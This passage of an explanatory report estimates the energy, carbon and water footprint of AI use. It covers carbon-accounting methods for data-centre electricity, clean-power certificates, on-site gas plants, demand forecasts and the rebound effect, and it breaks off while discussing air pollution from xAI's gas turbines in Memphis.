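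Bistline and colleagues would divide training emissions by the number of tokens the model actually processed, so a model that is soon replaced has higher training emissions per token. Customers who have already filed their annual accounts would then have to revise them. Bistline and colleagues recommend reporting training on a separate line, which at least lets a company correct that figure without changing the rest.

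### Past training or the next model

Asking one more question adds nothing to the emissions from a training run that is already over. Bistline and colleagues call training a sunk cost that customers can't reduce by choosing a cleaner region or a more efficient provider.

Bistline and colleagues still include training in company accounts because they treat a model as a capital good, like a factory that makes products for years. International standards for life-cycle assessment include capital goods unless their share is negligible. If every customer left training out because it had already happened, no customer's account would include its emissions, even though the developer trained the model because it expected those customers. This is a good reason to divide the training emissions among customers, but it doesn't show that any one customer caused a particular part of them.

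Demand has a stronger causal link to the next model. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025. Companies spend on that scale because they expect people to use the result. But the link is only partial. Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.5 billion covered less than half of its expenses, so investors paid for much of the research. A company may also train a new model to keep up with competitors even if its own sales are flat. Free users bring in little money directly, but a large audience helps persuade investors.

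Counting past rather than future training changes the result considerably when a company is growing fast. OpenAI's computing capacity rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Averaging the capacities at the start and end of each year gives 0.4 gigawatts for 2024 and 1.25 for 2025. Serving took about half of the 2025 capacity, or about 0.63 gigawatts. Research took more than half of the 2024 capacity, or between 0.2 and 0.4 gigawatts.

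| Research charged to OpenAI's 2025 answers | Addition to the electricity for serving |
|---|---|
| None, because it is already done | 0% |
| Research done in 2024 | 32 to 64% |
| Research done in 2025, mostly for later models | About 100% |

An annual inventory should use the past share, which matches how companies account for buildings and machines. A hospital considering a five-year contract has more reason to count the research that its payments will fund. Assigning both to customers would count the same research twice, first as preparation for the next model and then as part of that model's past share once it is in use.

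Users have little say in how much a developer trains, and some researchers would rather put the duty on developers. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, propose compulsory life-cycle assessments before a company releases a model, deploys it at scale or greatly expands its infrastructure. An assessment just before release comes too late to prevent the emissions from that model's final training run, but one before a major expansion could still affect how much computing the company has for training later models.

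## Convert electricity into carbon emissions

The formula multiplies the electricity used to produce an answer by its carbon intensity, but the same electricity can have more than one carbon intensity. Google reports both 345 and 94 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour for its data centres in 2024, and neither number measures how emissions change when people use more AI.

### Four carbon intensities for the same electricity

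Since 2015 the Greenhouse Gas Protocol has required companies to report emissions from purchased electricity in two ways, location-based and market-based. Economists also use two marginal methods, which estimate the extra emissions from using more electricity.

| Method | What it measures | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Location-based | Average emissions of the local grid | Divide the grid's yearly emissions by the electricity it supplies |
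| Market-based | Emissions of the electricity a company has contracted to buy | Apply each contract's rate to the electricity it covers and a default rate to the rest |
| Short-run marginal | Extra emissions from today's power stations when demand rises | Find out which stations raise their output in that hour |
| Long-run marginal | Extra emissions when demand stays higher for years and companies build in response | Model the grid with and without the extra demand and compare the two |

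An imaginary grid gets half its power from nuclear plants, which always run at full output, and half from gas plants that emit 400 grams per kilowatt-hour. Its location-based rate is about 200 grams. An extra kilowatt-hour tonight must come from gas, so the short-run marginal rate is 400. If demand stays high and a utility builds a wind farm to meet it, the long-run marginal rate could be close to zero, but if the utility builds another gas plant, that rate stays at 400. In any of these cases, a company on this grid that buys enough wind power under contract can report a market-based rate of zero.

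Most academic studies use grid averages because these are the easiest to find, according to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*. Companies that buy a lot of clean power tend to prefer the market-based method, which Elsworth and colleagues used for Gemini. Short-run rates suit people who want to move computing to cleaner hours. Bistline and colleagues consider long-run rates more appropriate in theory for large, growing loads such as data centres. However, few companies use them, and researchers disagree about how to calculate them.

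### One prompt under every method

The table applies different rates to the 0.24 Wh that Google metered for its median Gemini prompt.

| Supply and method | Grams of CO2e per kWh | Emissions from 0.24 Wh |
|---|---|---|
| Low-carbon grid, average | 57 | 0.014 g |
| Google, market-based | 94 | 0.023 g |
| Long-run marginal (illustrative) | 270 to 470 | 0.06 to 0.11 g |
| Google, location-based | 345 | 0.083 g |
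| Short-run marginal, efficient gas plant | 400 | 0.096 g |
| Gas plant at the data centre | 640 | 0.15 g |
| Short-run marginal, coal plant | 1,000 | 0.24 g |

The low-carbon rate is for the electricity used to train BLOOM, and the 640 grams for on-site gas is the default in Sustainable AI Group's dashboard. The rates for the efficient gas plant and the coal plant are typical round numbers. The long-run range is based on a forecast discussed below.

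The electricity for the same computation therefore causes 11 times as much carbon at a data centre with its own gas plant as at one on the low-carbon grid. Making the hardware adds about 0.010 grams in either place, so the total is about seven times as high. The totals differ because generating the electricity burns more fuel in one place than in the other, whereas Google's two rates differ nearly fourfold because they account for the same electricity in different ways.

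The choice of method also changes how fast emissions seem to fall. Between 2023 and 2024, Google's location-based rate fell by 6%, from 366 to 345 grams, while its market-based rate fell by 30%, from 135 to 94. The electricity emissions of a median Gemini prompt fell 47-fold with the market-based rates, but would have fallen about 35-fold with the location-based rates.

### Whether certificates add clean power

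Google's clean-energy purchases account for the 251-gram difference between its two rates. A wind farm can sell a certificate for each megawatt-hour it generates, separately from the electricity. A company that buys the certificate can count a megawatt-hour of its own use as wind power, even if its computers ran on electricity from a gas plant.

Critics object that buying certificates may not reduce emissions. If a wind farm already exists and would have run anyway, buying its certificate transfers the right to claim clean power from one company to another, and total emissions stay the same. Jones reports in *Emission Impossible* that between 2021 and 2025 the median location-based emissions of S&P 500 companies fell by about 39%, while their median market-based emissions fell by about 59%. Nvidia reported zero market-based emissions from purchased electricity in 2025 despite substantial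 location-based ones.

Companies reply that their long contracts finance new plants. A developer with a guaranteed buyer for 15 years can borrow money to build a solar farm that banks would otherwise consider too risky. This argument is good when the contract is signed before construction, but weak when the company buys a cheap certificate from an old dam. The market-based method gives the same deduction for both, so readers can't tell from a low figure which kind the company bought.

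A company's emissions can rise even when it has enough clean power on paper to match its energy use. *How Amazon matched its global energy use with clean power* (Holder, 2026) reports that Amazon matched all its energy use in this way, but its emissions still rose.

A market-based figure for a single product can also mislead because it depends on how the company divides its clean power among its products. Suppose a company buys enough clean power to cover half its electricity use, and its chatbot uses a tenth of the total. If the company assigned the clean power to the chatbot first, it could report zero emissions for every answer without buying any more. Bistline and colleagues therefore recommend that providers allocate clean power in proportion to each product's electricity use and disclose how they did it.

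### Matching by the year or by the hour

A company can currently match its electricity use with certificates over a whole year, so a data centre can use certificates from midday solar power to cover electricity it consumed at night.

A data centre that uses 1 megawatt-hour every hour needs 24 a day. If it buys 24 megawatt-hours of solar power a day, all generated over eight hours, it is 100% renewable under annual matching. Under hourly matching, solar covers only 8 of the 24 megawatt-hours it uses. If gas supplied the other 16 at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, the data centre's market-based rate would be 267 grams per kilowatt-hour instead of zero. To lower that rate, the company would have to buy wind power or batteries that supply electricity at night.

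Some companies already keep hourly records. *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026) describes how Google uses certificates that record the hour of generation. *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* (Wright, 2026) reports that new rules from the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' climate goals, will require major energy users to disclose how closely their clean energy purchases match their electricity use each hour. The initiative does not yet require the matching itself.

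### The fight over the new rules

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol began revising its electricity rules in 2022. Its proposal would keep both standard figures but require large organisations to match clean-power certificates to their electricity use hour by hour. The power would also have to come from somewhere that could plausibly deliver it to the company's site. For unmatched electricity, companies would use the emissions rate for power that nobody else has claimed, or a fossil-fuel rate if they don't know that rate. Smaller organisations could keep annual matching, and existing long-term contracts would get special treatment.

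GHG Protocol's Scope 2 consultation received nearly 1,100 responses between October 2025 and January 2026, and its *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) describes support for hourly matching as low. Only 22% of respondents and 12% of businesses strongly favoured it, according to Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul*. Companies, industry groups and consultants made up 62% of respondents, so the result mostly reflects the views of organisations that would have to comply and their advisers.

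Opposition was strongest among companies and industry groups. *Apple, Amazon, Schneider Electric warn GHG Protocol* covers a letter warning that tougher rules would slow companies' move to clean energy. Opponents also worry about the cost of collecting and auditing hourly data. Reporting programmes and data providers were more supportive, while charities and academics were split. The requirement that clean power be deliverable was more popular, with more support than opposition among charities, academics and government institutions.

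Opponents of the proposal think that simple rules encourage more companies to buy clean power, which leads to more wind and solar farms. Supporters think this demand leads to few new projects unless the rules tie each claim to the right time and place, and some would also accept only newer projects.

WattTime, a nonprofit, wants companies to be credited instead for the emissions their investments avoid, even on distant grids. A solar farm that displaces coal would count for more than one on a grid that is already clean. WattTime's co-founder Gavin McCormick told Trellis that this would be "cheap but more impactful". But the credit would depend on an estimate of what would have happened without the investment, which can't be checked by measurement.

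In July 2026 the Protocol's standards board asked its working group to develop several market-based approaches that reflect these different views. Argus Media expected a second consultation later in the year and a new standard in 2027 (*GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms*, 2026). In October, Worland still described who is responsible for each ton of emissions as a question for the coming months and years (*Carbon Accounting May Be the Most Important Climate Fight*, 2026).

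Companies can keep using annual matching until the new standard appears. If the standard introduces hourly matching, many market-based figures will rise even though nothing has changed at the power stations. A company that keeps hourly electricity records now can later recalculate its older figures.

### Why growing demand calls for a long-run rate

A single query today runs on power from existing stations, so a short-run rate describes its emissions well. But when millions of people use more AI every year, utilities build new power stations to supply them. In Louisiana, the local utility increased the number of gas plants it planned from three to ten as Meta expanded its plans for a data centre, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising reporting by MIT Technology Review.

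PJM, the largest American grid operator, accepted proposals for more than 200 gigawatts of new power projects in August 2026, nearly half of it gas-fired. Kevin Kircher of Purdue University calculated that building all of it would raise the fossil-fuel share on PJM's grid from 61% to 67%. The grid's current average emissions per kilowatt-hour would then understate the emissions from new demand. Developers will probably not build every project, so the calculation is a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size.

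Capacity is also a poor guide to emissions, because gas plants can run all night, unlike solar farms. In 2025 the research firm BloombergNEF expected renewables and storage to provide more than half of the new capacity that data centres worldwide will need by 2035. It still expected fossil fuels to generate almost two-thirds of the extra electricity, partly because data centres may keep old coal and gas plants open (Energy Connects, *AI to Prop Up Fossil Fuels and Slow Emissions Decline, BNEF Says*).

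That forecast gives a rough long-run rate. If two-thirds of the extra electricity comes from gas at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour and the rest emits nothing, the rate is about 270 grams. If coal supplies half of the fossil share, the rate is about 470 grams. These two figures, shown in the table above, lie on either side of Google's location-based 345 grams. The grid average is therefore an acceptable substitute for a long-run rate in a rough worldwide estimate, though it can be badly wrong for a particular place.

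The answer also depends on how far ahead the estimator looks. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026) models a case with high data-centre demand, in which equipment shortages and slow permitting prevent much new supply from arriving by 2030, so existing gas and coal plants run more. By 2035, the extra supply is mostly solar and wind if conditions favour them, or mostly gas if gas is cheap and clean equipment is expensive.

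Long-run rates matter most for a company planning to build on a clean grid. Its location-based figure will be low, but if the region's dams already sell all their power, a gas plant may have to meet the demand that a new data centre adds. The low-carbon figure of 0.014 grams applies to the average user of such a grid and may not reflect the effect of a new one. Where a law caps power-station emissions, the marginal effect also depends on how the cap works.

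### Gas plants at the data centre

Many developers plan to build their own power plants because connecting a data centre to the American grid can take years. Bistline and colleagues write that roughly 30% of planned US data-centre capacity will run on power generated on site, nearly 75% of it from natural gas. Both numbers come from the research firm Cleanview, whose counts have since changed.

| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
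|---|---|---|---|
| Planned on-site capacity | 56 GW | About 90 GW | Over 115 GW (gas only) |
| Share of planned US data-centre capacity | About 30% | More than 25% | Not given |
| Under construction | Not given | 1.1 GW | 15.8 GW |
| Operating | Not given | 2.0 GW | 4.9 GW |

Cleanview's first report put on-site power at 30% of planned U.S. data center capacity, as the American Public Power Association confirms. Marcellus Drilling News' *Nearly 75% of Planned On-Site Power at U.S. Data Centers is Natgas* confirms the gas share. Together, these figures imply on-site gas equal to about 22% of planned capacity. By June, on-site power's share had fallen to just over 25% because developers' total plans had grown even faster than their plans for on-site power.

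The claim is also about planned capacity. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid* reports that 60% of the on-site capacity counted in June existed only as announcements or early plans. Developers often propose several sites and intend to build one. The October figures in Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026) show about 4% of the planned gas capacity operating and another 14% under construction.

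Construction has grown, but the table exaggerates how much. It shows a 14-fold rise, while *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026) says that capacity under construction roughly quadrupled after the June report. Cleanview changed how it tracks these plants in October, which probably explains the mismatch.

On-site plants usually emit more per kilowatt-hour than the grid. About 40% of American electricity comes from nuclear power and renewables, whereas an on-site gas plant generates all of its electricity from gas. The most efficient gas turbines are also hard to buy quickly, so developers use truck-mounted generators, converted aircraft engines and other less efficient machines. BloombergNEF estimates that the planned plants could emit 345 million tonnes of CO2e a year by 2035 if all of them are built, 152 million more than the grid would emit to supply the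 same electricity. That is about 1.8 times the grid's emissions, close to the ratio between CLEER's 640 grams and Google's location-based 345 grams.

The gap is smaller if the grid would have needed a new gas plant to supply the data centre anyway. On-site gas at 640 grams emits 1.6 times as much as an efficient gas plant at 400 grams. Some developers plan to use their turbines only until they get a grid connection, but Musfika Mishi of BloombergNEF warns of "fossil fuel lock-in", since a plant that is already paid for is cheap to keep running.

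Standard accounting also doesn't work properly for data centres that burn gas on site. Grid averages exclude this power, so a customer who uses the local average to estimate an answer's emissions will probably get too low a figure. The data centre's operator can't use renewable certificates to cancel scope 1 emissions from turbines it owns. If another company owns the plant and sells the power under contract, the operator counts the emissions in its market-based scope 2 total. Bistline and colleagues note that there is no established method for passing the resulting emissions rate on to business customers.

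The calculation is in one respect easier for a data centre with no grid connection, because nearly every extra kilowatt-hour comes from the same kind of gas plant, so the average and marginal emission rates are almost the same. The customer then needs to know only how much of the service runs at such sites. AI developers rarely disclose this, although Thomas reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed leases for more than 10 gigawatts of on-site power and that Anthropic is now among the largest buyers.

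### How to report the result

Electricity should come first, in kilowatt-hours, because it doesn't depend on any of these disputes and anyone can convert it again when the rules change. It also lets a company see whether its emissions fell because it used less power or because it bought more certificates. Both standard carbon figures should follow, with the year of the rates. For a million median Gemini prompts, the entry would read:

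```
electricity                    240 kWh
location-based emissions        83 kg CO2e  (345 g/kWh, 2024)
market-based emissions          23 kg CO2e  (94 g/kWh, 2024)
not included                   training, hardware
```

For most customers these are scope 3 emissions, for which the Greenhouse Gas Protocol doesn't yet formally endorse the market-based method. Bistline and colleagues still recommend reporting both the market-based and location-based figures, because a customer who reports only the location-based one gives its provider no credit for buying clean power. If a company can publish only one figure, the location-based one is safer for comparing providers because certificates can't lower it. However, it needs a correction for on-site gas. For example, if a provider generates a fifth of its power on site at 640 grams and takes the rest from a grid at 345, the combined rate is 404 grams.

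The report should include a marginal figure only when a decision depends on it, and should never add it to the other two figures. Someone choosing whether to run a large batch of work at noon or midnight needs short-run rates for those hours. A hospital group signing a five-year contract, or a government deciding whether to approve a data centre, needs a long-run rate, preferably given as a range with the assumed new power stations listed.

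## Check the figure against total data-centre demand

A typical chat answer uses about 0.3 Wh, yet AI's total electricity use is large enough to change national forecasts. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a billion ordinary queries a day use 0.73 GWh, or about 0.27 terawatt-hours a year (one terawatt-hour, or TWh, is a billion kWh). Ostrovsky puts AI's worldwide power use in mid-2026 at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's peak demand. Twenty gigawatts running all year is 175 TWh, about 650 times the annual total for those billion daily queries.

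These figures don't contradict each other, because most of the 175 TWh goes to uses other than ordinary chat. Dividing that total by ten billion queries a day would give 48 Wh per query, which is far too high for a short answer.

The 175 TWh may also be too high, because data centres rarely draw all the power they can. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which models American data centres for the US government, puts their average use at around 50% of the grid capacity they request (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*). If the 20 GW is AI sites' maximum draw rather than their average, the yearly total is nearer 88 TWh.

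### What fills the gap

The table adds up the uses for which earlier sections give an energy figure. The amounts of use are deliberately generous guesses.

| Use | Assumption | TWh a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 10 billion queries a day | 2.7 |
| Long reasoning | A tenth of those queries are long | 3.5 more |
| Coding agents | 10 million people who use as much as Hausfather | 11 |
| Video | 100 million clips a day at 67 Wh | 2.4 |
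| Idle servers | Everything above takes 1.6 times as much | 12 more |
| Training and research | 35 to 50% of all AI electricity | 17 to 32 |
| Total | | About 50 to 65 |

Ten billion queries a day is about the number of web searches, and four times what ChatGPT handled in July 2025. Even so, ordinary chat accounts for only about 5% of the total. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), similarly calculates that replacing every conventional web search with a simple AI text query would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use now.

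The figure for idle servers allows for spare capacity outside the busiest hours. Smith and colleagues assume that by 2030 servers answering requests will run at 20% of their computing capacity on average, and that an idle server draws 20% of its maximum power. For a 10 kW server that draws 7 kW when working:

```
average power = 7 kW × 0.2 + 2 kW × 0.8 = 3.0 kW
```

The machines use more than half of that electricity while idle. Each hour of full work therefore takes 15 kWh instead of 7, about 2.1 times as much. Oviedo and colleagues' 31% allowance already covers part of this, which leaves a factor of about 1.6. The 20% utilisation figure comes from conversations with industry experts, and Smith and colleagues say nobody has data to verify it. In Google's measurements, idle machines accounted for only a tenth of a prompt's energy, which suggests that a well-run service wastes much less.

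The range for training and research comes from two sources. OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and serving in 2025. Smith and colleagues attribute 35% of AI servers' power to training in 2024, falling to about 20% in 2030. Their shares cover all AI servers, including those of companies that run models but never train large ones.

The total still accounts for only between a third and three-quarters of AI's electricity. Much of the rest probably goes to business software that calls models automatically and to systems that recommend posts, videos and advertisements, but neither has a public count of requests. In Smith and colleagues' chip data, Meta's own accelerators, which it designed largely for ranking posts and advertisements, made up roughly one in eight of those shipped in 2024. This hints at the scale of recommendation systems, but chip counts don't measure electricity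 use, so this part of the gap remains a guess.

### Current totals and forecasts

| Scope | Latest estimate | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| All data centres, worldwide (IEA) | 485 TWh in 2025, or 1.7% of electricity | 950 TWh, or about 3% |
| All data centres, US (Smith and colleagues) | 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% | 649 TWh, or 11.8% (range 9.5 to 15.3%) |
| All data centres, US (EPRI) | 4 to 5% | 9 to 17% |

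EPRI, the Electric Power Research Institute, is an American research organisation for the power industry. Its forecast comes from *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026). The 1.7% is based on the world total of 28,600 TWh in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026).

All these figures include ordinary computing such as email and online shopping. The IEA pages give no total for AI alone, but their growth rates imply a rough upper limit. Data centres used 415 TWh in 2024, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, so their consumption grew by 70 TWh in 2025. Consumption at AI-focused data centres grew by 50%, so that growth made up a third of their 2025 total. If other data centres didn't cut their use, AI-focused ones added at most 70 TWh and therefore used at most 210 TWh in 2025. The IEA expects consumption at AI-focused data centres to triple by 2030.

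Smith and colleagues forecast that AI servers will use 55% of US data centres' electricity in 2030, or about 357 TWh. Cooling and other overhead would raise that to about 405 TWh. Ostrovsky forecasts 100 GW for American AI data centres by the end of the decade if current trends continue. If that figure is capacity and the sites use half of it on average, they would use 438 TWh a year, which is close to the 405 TWh estimate.

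The estimates from the IEA and from Smith and colleagues are harder to reconcile. If both are right, the United States will use 68% of all data-centre electricity in 2030, and consumption in the rest of the world will barely grow. In 2025 the IEA expected American data centres to use only about 430 TWh in 2030. Smith and colleagues describe the IEA's method as broadly similar to theirs and attribute the difference to assumptions about chip shipments. Their estimate may be somewhat high, because it counts every custom AI chip shipped worldwide as going to the United States. In a scenario with 15% fewer accelerators, the 2030 total falls to 578 TWh.

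Data centres account for a larger share of the growth in electricity use than of the total. They accounted for about 8% of the worldwide increase in 2025, and Smith and colleagues forecast that they will account for a third of the American increase between 2024 and 2030. In *IEA*, an article for the climate publication Carbon Brief, Evans (2026) reports that the main scenarios in the IEA's November 2026 annual outlook changed little from the year before.

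### Shares of emissions

Data centres' share of greenhouse gas emissions is smaller than their share of electricity use, because cars, factories, farms and heating also emit greenhouse gases. The IEA expects data centres' emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, which would be about 2% of emissions from electricity generation. This implies that they now emit about 175 million tonnes, or roughly 0.3% of the world's 55 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases. AI causes only part of those data-centre emissions.

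That part is hard to isolate from company reports. Google's 37% rise in electricity use and the rise in Amazon's emissions are company-wide figures, and Amazon's includes warehouses and delivery vans. According to the IEA, five technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, so part of any rise in their emissions comes from construction for later years.

### An estimate of 1.2%

Kolasi's *The Global Energy and Emissions Footprint of AI Diffusion* gives a much higher figure, attributing 1.2% of the world's 2026 greenhouse gas emissions to AI. Most of the difference comes from what each estimate counts.

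| What the total includes | Million tonnes of CO2e | Share of world emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for AI in data centres | 145 | 0.3% |
| Also chips, materials, construction, transport and land | 338 | 0.6% |
| Also all industrial robots | 389 | 0.7% |
| Also a rebound effect | 650 | 1.2% |

The electricity figure for AI is 40% of 788 TWh, a total for all data centres that includes cryptocurrency mining and small server rooms. The same share of the IEA's 485 TWh would produce 89 million tonnes of emissions.

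Kolasi makes a good case for including the supply chain, as life-cycle studies of other industries do. But the largest supply-chain item, 76 million tonnes for chips, looks far too high. Kolasi assigns AI 40% of the whole semiconductor industry's emissions, partly because AI chips bring in about half of the industry's revenue. At Nvidia's figure of 164 kg per H100 card, twenty million cards a year, more than Smith and colleagues forecast for the United States in 2030, would cause about 3.3 million tonnes. Newer cards contain more silicon and servers hold other chips too, but these would have to raise the total more than twentyfold to reach Kolasi's figure.

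Kolasi counts any system based on neural networks or symbolic logic as AI, and therefore includes all the electricity that about 5 million industrial robots use. An estimate of the footprint of chatbots and agents should leave the robots out.

The rebound item is the largest and the weakest. Kolasi assumes that AI saves ten units of energy elsewhere for each unit it uses, and that extra consumption then cancels 140% of the saving. The result depends entirely on that percentage:

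| Assumed rebound | Change in yearly energy use |
|---|---|
| 90% | 142 TWh less |
| 100% | None |
| 140% | 568 TWh more |

The conversion to emissions also seems to contain an error. The 568 TWh is primary energy, which includes the heat that power stations waste, but Kolasi multiplies it by 460 grams per kilowatt-hour, the rate for electricity. Kolasi's figures for data centres work out at about 205 grams per kilowatt-hour of primary energy. At that rate, the rebound causes 116 million tonnes of emissions instead of 261 million, and the total falls to about 0.9% of world emissions. Kolasi presents the estimate as a first approximation. Its most useful part is the 0.6% for data centres and their supply chain, though that is probably also too high because of the chips.

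### When efficiency increases consumption

The rebound effect is the rise in use that follows when efficiency makes something cheaper. Economists measure it as the share of the expected saving that the extra use cancels. Suppose a service uses 100 GWh a year and its engineers halve the energy per answer, so that the expected saving is 50 GWh:

| Extra answers caused by the lower cost | Electricity afterwards | Rebound |
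|---|---|---|
| None | 50 GWh | 0% |
| 50% more | 75 GWh | 50% |
| Twice as many in total | 100 GWh | 100% |
| Three times as many in total | 150 GWh | 200% |

A rebound above 100% is called the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the nineteenth century that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. Kolasi considers data centres a standard example and adds steel, fertiliser and irrigation.

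AI appears to fit the paradox. The IEA reports that the energy per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, while electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by half in 2025. But the paradox applies only if efficiency caused the growth, and other changes may have contributed. Models became more capable, investors paid for expansion, and companies built AI into products that people already used. ChatGPT grew from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to about a billion in June 2026, according to Ostrovsky, and many of them pay nothing, so a cheaper answer doesn't change the price they face. Efficiency may also have prevented an even larger rise in electricity use.

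Better evidence would come from a provider cutting the price of one unchanged model because it had become cheaper to run, while the price of a similar model stayed the same. If the price halved and customers used more than twice as many tokens, without merely switching from other models, efficiency would have increased total consumption. Comparing total use before and after an improvement can't show this, because quality and the number of users change at the same time.

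The kind of efficiency also matters. Electricity costs little compared with chips. If it makes up a tenth of the cost of an answer, a cooling system that halves electricity use lowers the cost by only 5%, and it's hard to believe people would ask twice as many questions in response. Software that halves both chip time and electricity halves most of the cost, so a doubling of use is much more plausible.

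Shortages probably make the rebound large for now. The IEA expects memory for AI chips to remain scarce until at least the end of 2027. A company that already uses every chip it can get at busy times will probably use faster software to serve more requests on the same machines, so its electricity use will hardly fall. That would be a rebound of close to 100%, but it wouldn't be evidence of a rebound above 100%. Oviedo and colleagues expect efficiency to restrain AI's energy use, but they also acknowledge that lower costs can lead to longer answers and more use.

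### Forecasts that failed

According to a 1999 forecast, the internet could use half of America's electricity by 2010. Oviedo and colleagues recount that data centres' share peaked at around 2%. A 2015 forecast put data centres' worldwide use at 8,000 TWh by 2030, more than eight times what the IEA now expects. Energy analysts such as Jonathan Koomey, Eric Masanet and Amory Lovins have long cited this record as a warning against extrapolating from a boom.

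Efficiency once kept up with demand for a long period, which supports their case but doesn't guarantee that it will do so again. American data centres used about 60 TWh of electricity a year from 2014 to 2016, according to Data Center Dynamics, even as people did more online. Their use then rose to 76 TWh in 2018 and, by Smith and colleagues' estimate, 192 TWh in 2024.

Recent corrections have also raised some estimates and lowered others. Oviedo and colleagues cite 600 to 800 TWh as the updated estimate for 2030, which is below the IEA's forecast. EPRI's latest range is 60% higher than its previous one, but Smith and colleagues lowered their estimates for 2023 and 2024, partly because companies had shipped fewer AI chips than earlier data showed. Forecasts of accelerator shipments in 2030 fell by as much as half between editions of the same industry data, while revenue forecasts rose, because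 manufacturers are selling fewer but more powerful chips.

Current forecasts rest on better evidence than the one from 1999. Smith and colleagues count the servers that companies have bought or are expected to buy, and multiply by the power each one draws. Their figure for idle power comes from measurements in a paper Koomey co-wrote. But chip orders extend only six months to two years ahead, so the forecasts for later years depend on analysts' guesses about sales. Those years also depend on investors, because the IEA says technology companies can no longer pay for all the construction themselves.

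A forecast for 2027 therefore deserves more confidence than one for 2030. Smith and colleagues' model can also be tested early, because it puts American data centres' electricity use at about 234 TWh in 2025 and 302 TWh in 2026. If the 2026 total is closer to 250 TWh, their forecast of 649 TWh for 2030 is probably too high.

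## Count the local costs: water, air pollution and electricity bills

Carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a power station emits it, so a total or an average describes that damage fairly well. The harm from water use, smog and higher electricity bills depends on where it happens. Using a litre of water matters more in a dry valley than beside a large river, and a turbine's exhaust does most harm to the people who live downwind.

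### Three water figures for one answer

Withdrawal is the water a plant takes from a river, an aquifer or the public supply. Consumption is the part it doesn't return, usually because the water evaporates. If a power station pumps a million litres of river water through its cooling system and returns 990,000, it has withdrawn a million litres and consumed 10,000.

Many data centres cool their machines by evaporating water, and the power stations that supply them consume water too. An operator can save water on site by using chillers instead, but these need more electricity, so some of the water consumption moves to the power station.

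| | Google, median Gemini prompt | Li and colleagues, GPT-3 | Mistral, 400-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water consumed | 0.26 mL | 10 to 50 mL | 45 mL |
| Electricity | 0.24 Wh | About 4 Wh | Not stated |
| Data-centre cooling | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Power stations | Left out | Counted | Counted |
| Making the hardware | Left out | Left out | Counted |

The other two figures come from the Gemini study by Elsworth and colleagues. Li and colleagues' range comes from their estimate that 10 to 50 medium-length answers consume a 500 mL bottle of water. For an average American site, they estimate 16.9 mL per answer, of which 2.2 mL evaporates at the data centre and the rest at power stations. If the answer had used 0.24 Wh instead of 4 Wh, their method would have given about 1 mL. The older model's higher electricity use explains a factor of about 17 between their figure and Google's.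 The remaining factor of about four comes from a difference in which water the studies count.

Mistral's figure of 45 mL is harder to explain. At Li and colleagues' average rate, a response that consumed that much water would use more than 10 Wh of electricity, but the rule of thumb gives only 0.4 Wh for 400 tokens. Like Mistral's carbon figure, the 45 mL should be used only for Mistral Large 2. Sam Altman's figure of 0.3 mL for a ChatGPT query is low enough to suggest that he counted only cooling.

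Estimates of the water used at power stations also vary. ABC News' *AI is an energy and water hog* (2026) reports a United Nations University forecast that generating electricity for data centres will require 9.3 trillion litres of water in 2030, or about 10 litres per kilowatt-hour. This is three times Li and colleagues' rate, probably in part because the two teams count different amounts of evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs. Depending on the rate used, a median Gemini prompt consumes 1 to 3 mL in total, and ten prompts a day consume 4 to 10 litres a year.

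One widely repeated comparison was wrong by a factor of a thousand. In her book *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao wrote that a data centre Google planned in Cerrillos, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the town's roughly 88,000 people. The writer Andy Masley noticed that this implied each resident used only about a fifth of a litre a day. Hao had read the town's consumption as litres when it was in cubic metres, and she acknowledged and corrected the mistake. If the centre had always drawn the maximum Google requested, it would have used about as much water as the whole town, which is still a serious demand on a dry region.

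The source of the water can matter as much as the amount. The same number of millilitres per answer could come from drinking water or recycled sewage. In Memphis, Tennessee, campaigners feared that Elon Musk's company xAI would cool its computers with water from the aquifer that supplies the city's drinking water. The company instead began building an $80 million plant to clean sewage for reuse, according to TIME's 2025 investigation *We Are the Last of the Forgotten*. A steelworks and the regional power utility also agreed to use the recycled water, which would end their use of the aquifer.

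### xAI's gas turbines in Memphis

Air pollution in Memphis has caused a much longer dispute. The local grid couldn't supply xAI's two data centres as quickly as the company wanted, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. These emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. One of them, nitrogen dioxide, can also aggravate asthma.

| | Colossus 1 | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the turbines | South-west Memphis, Tennessee | Southaven, Mississippi, just over the state line |
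| Most temporary turbines | 35 (421 MW) | 69 (about 1,775 MW) |
| Permanent turbines permitted | 15 | 41 |
| Board upheld the permit | December 2025 | November 2026 |

At TIME's request, researchers at the University of Tennessee compared satellite readings of nitrogen dioxide around Colossus 1 from before and after June 2024. The average concentration had risen by 3%. The peak had risen by 79% immediately around the data centre and by 9% in nearby Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood with a median income of $37,000.

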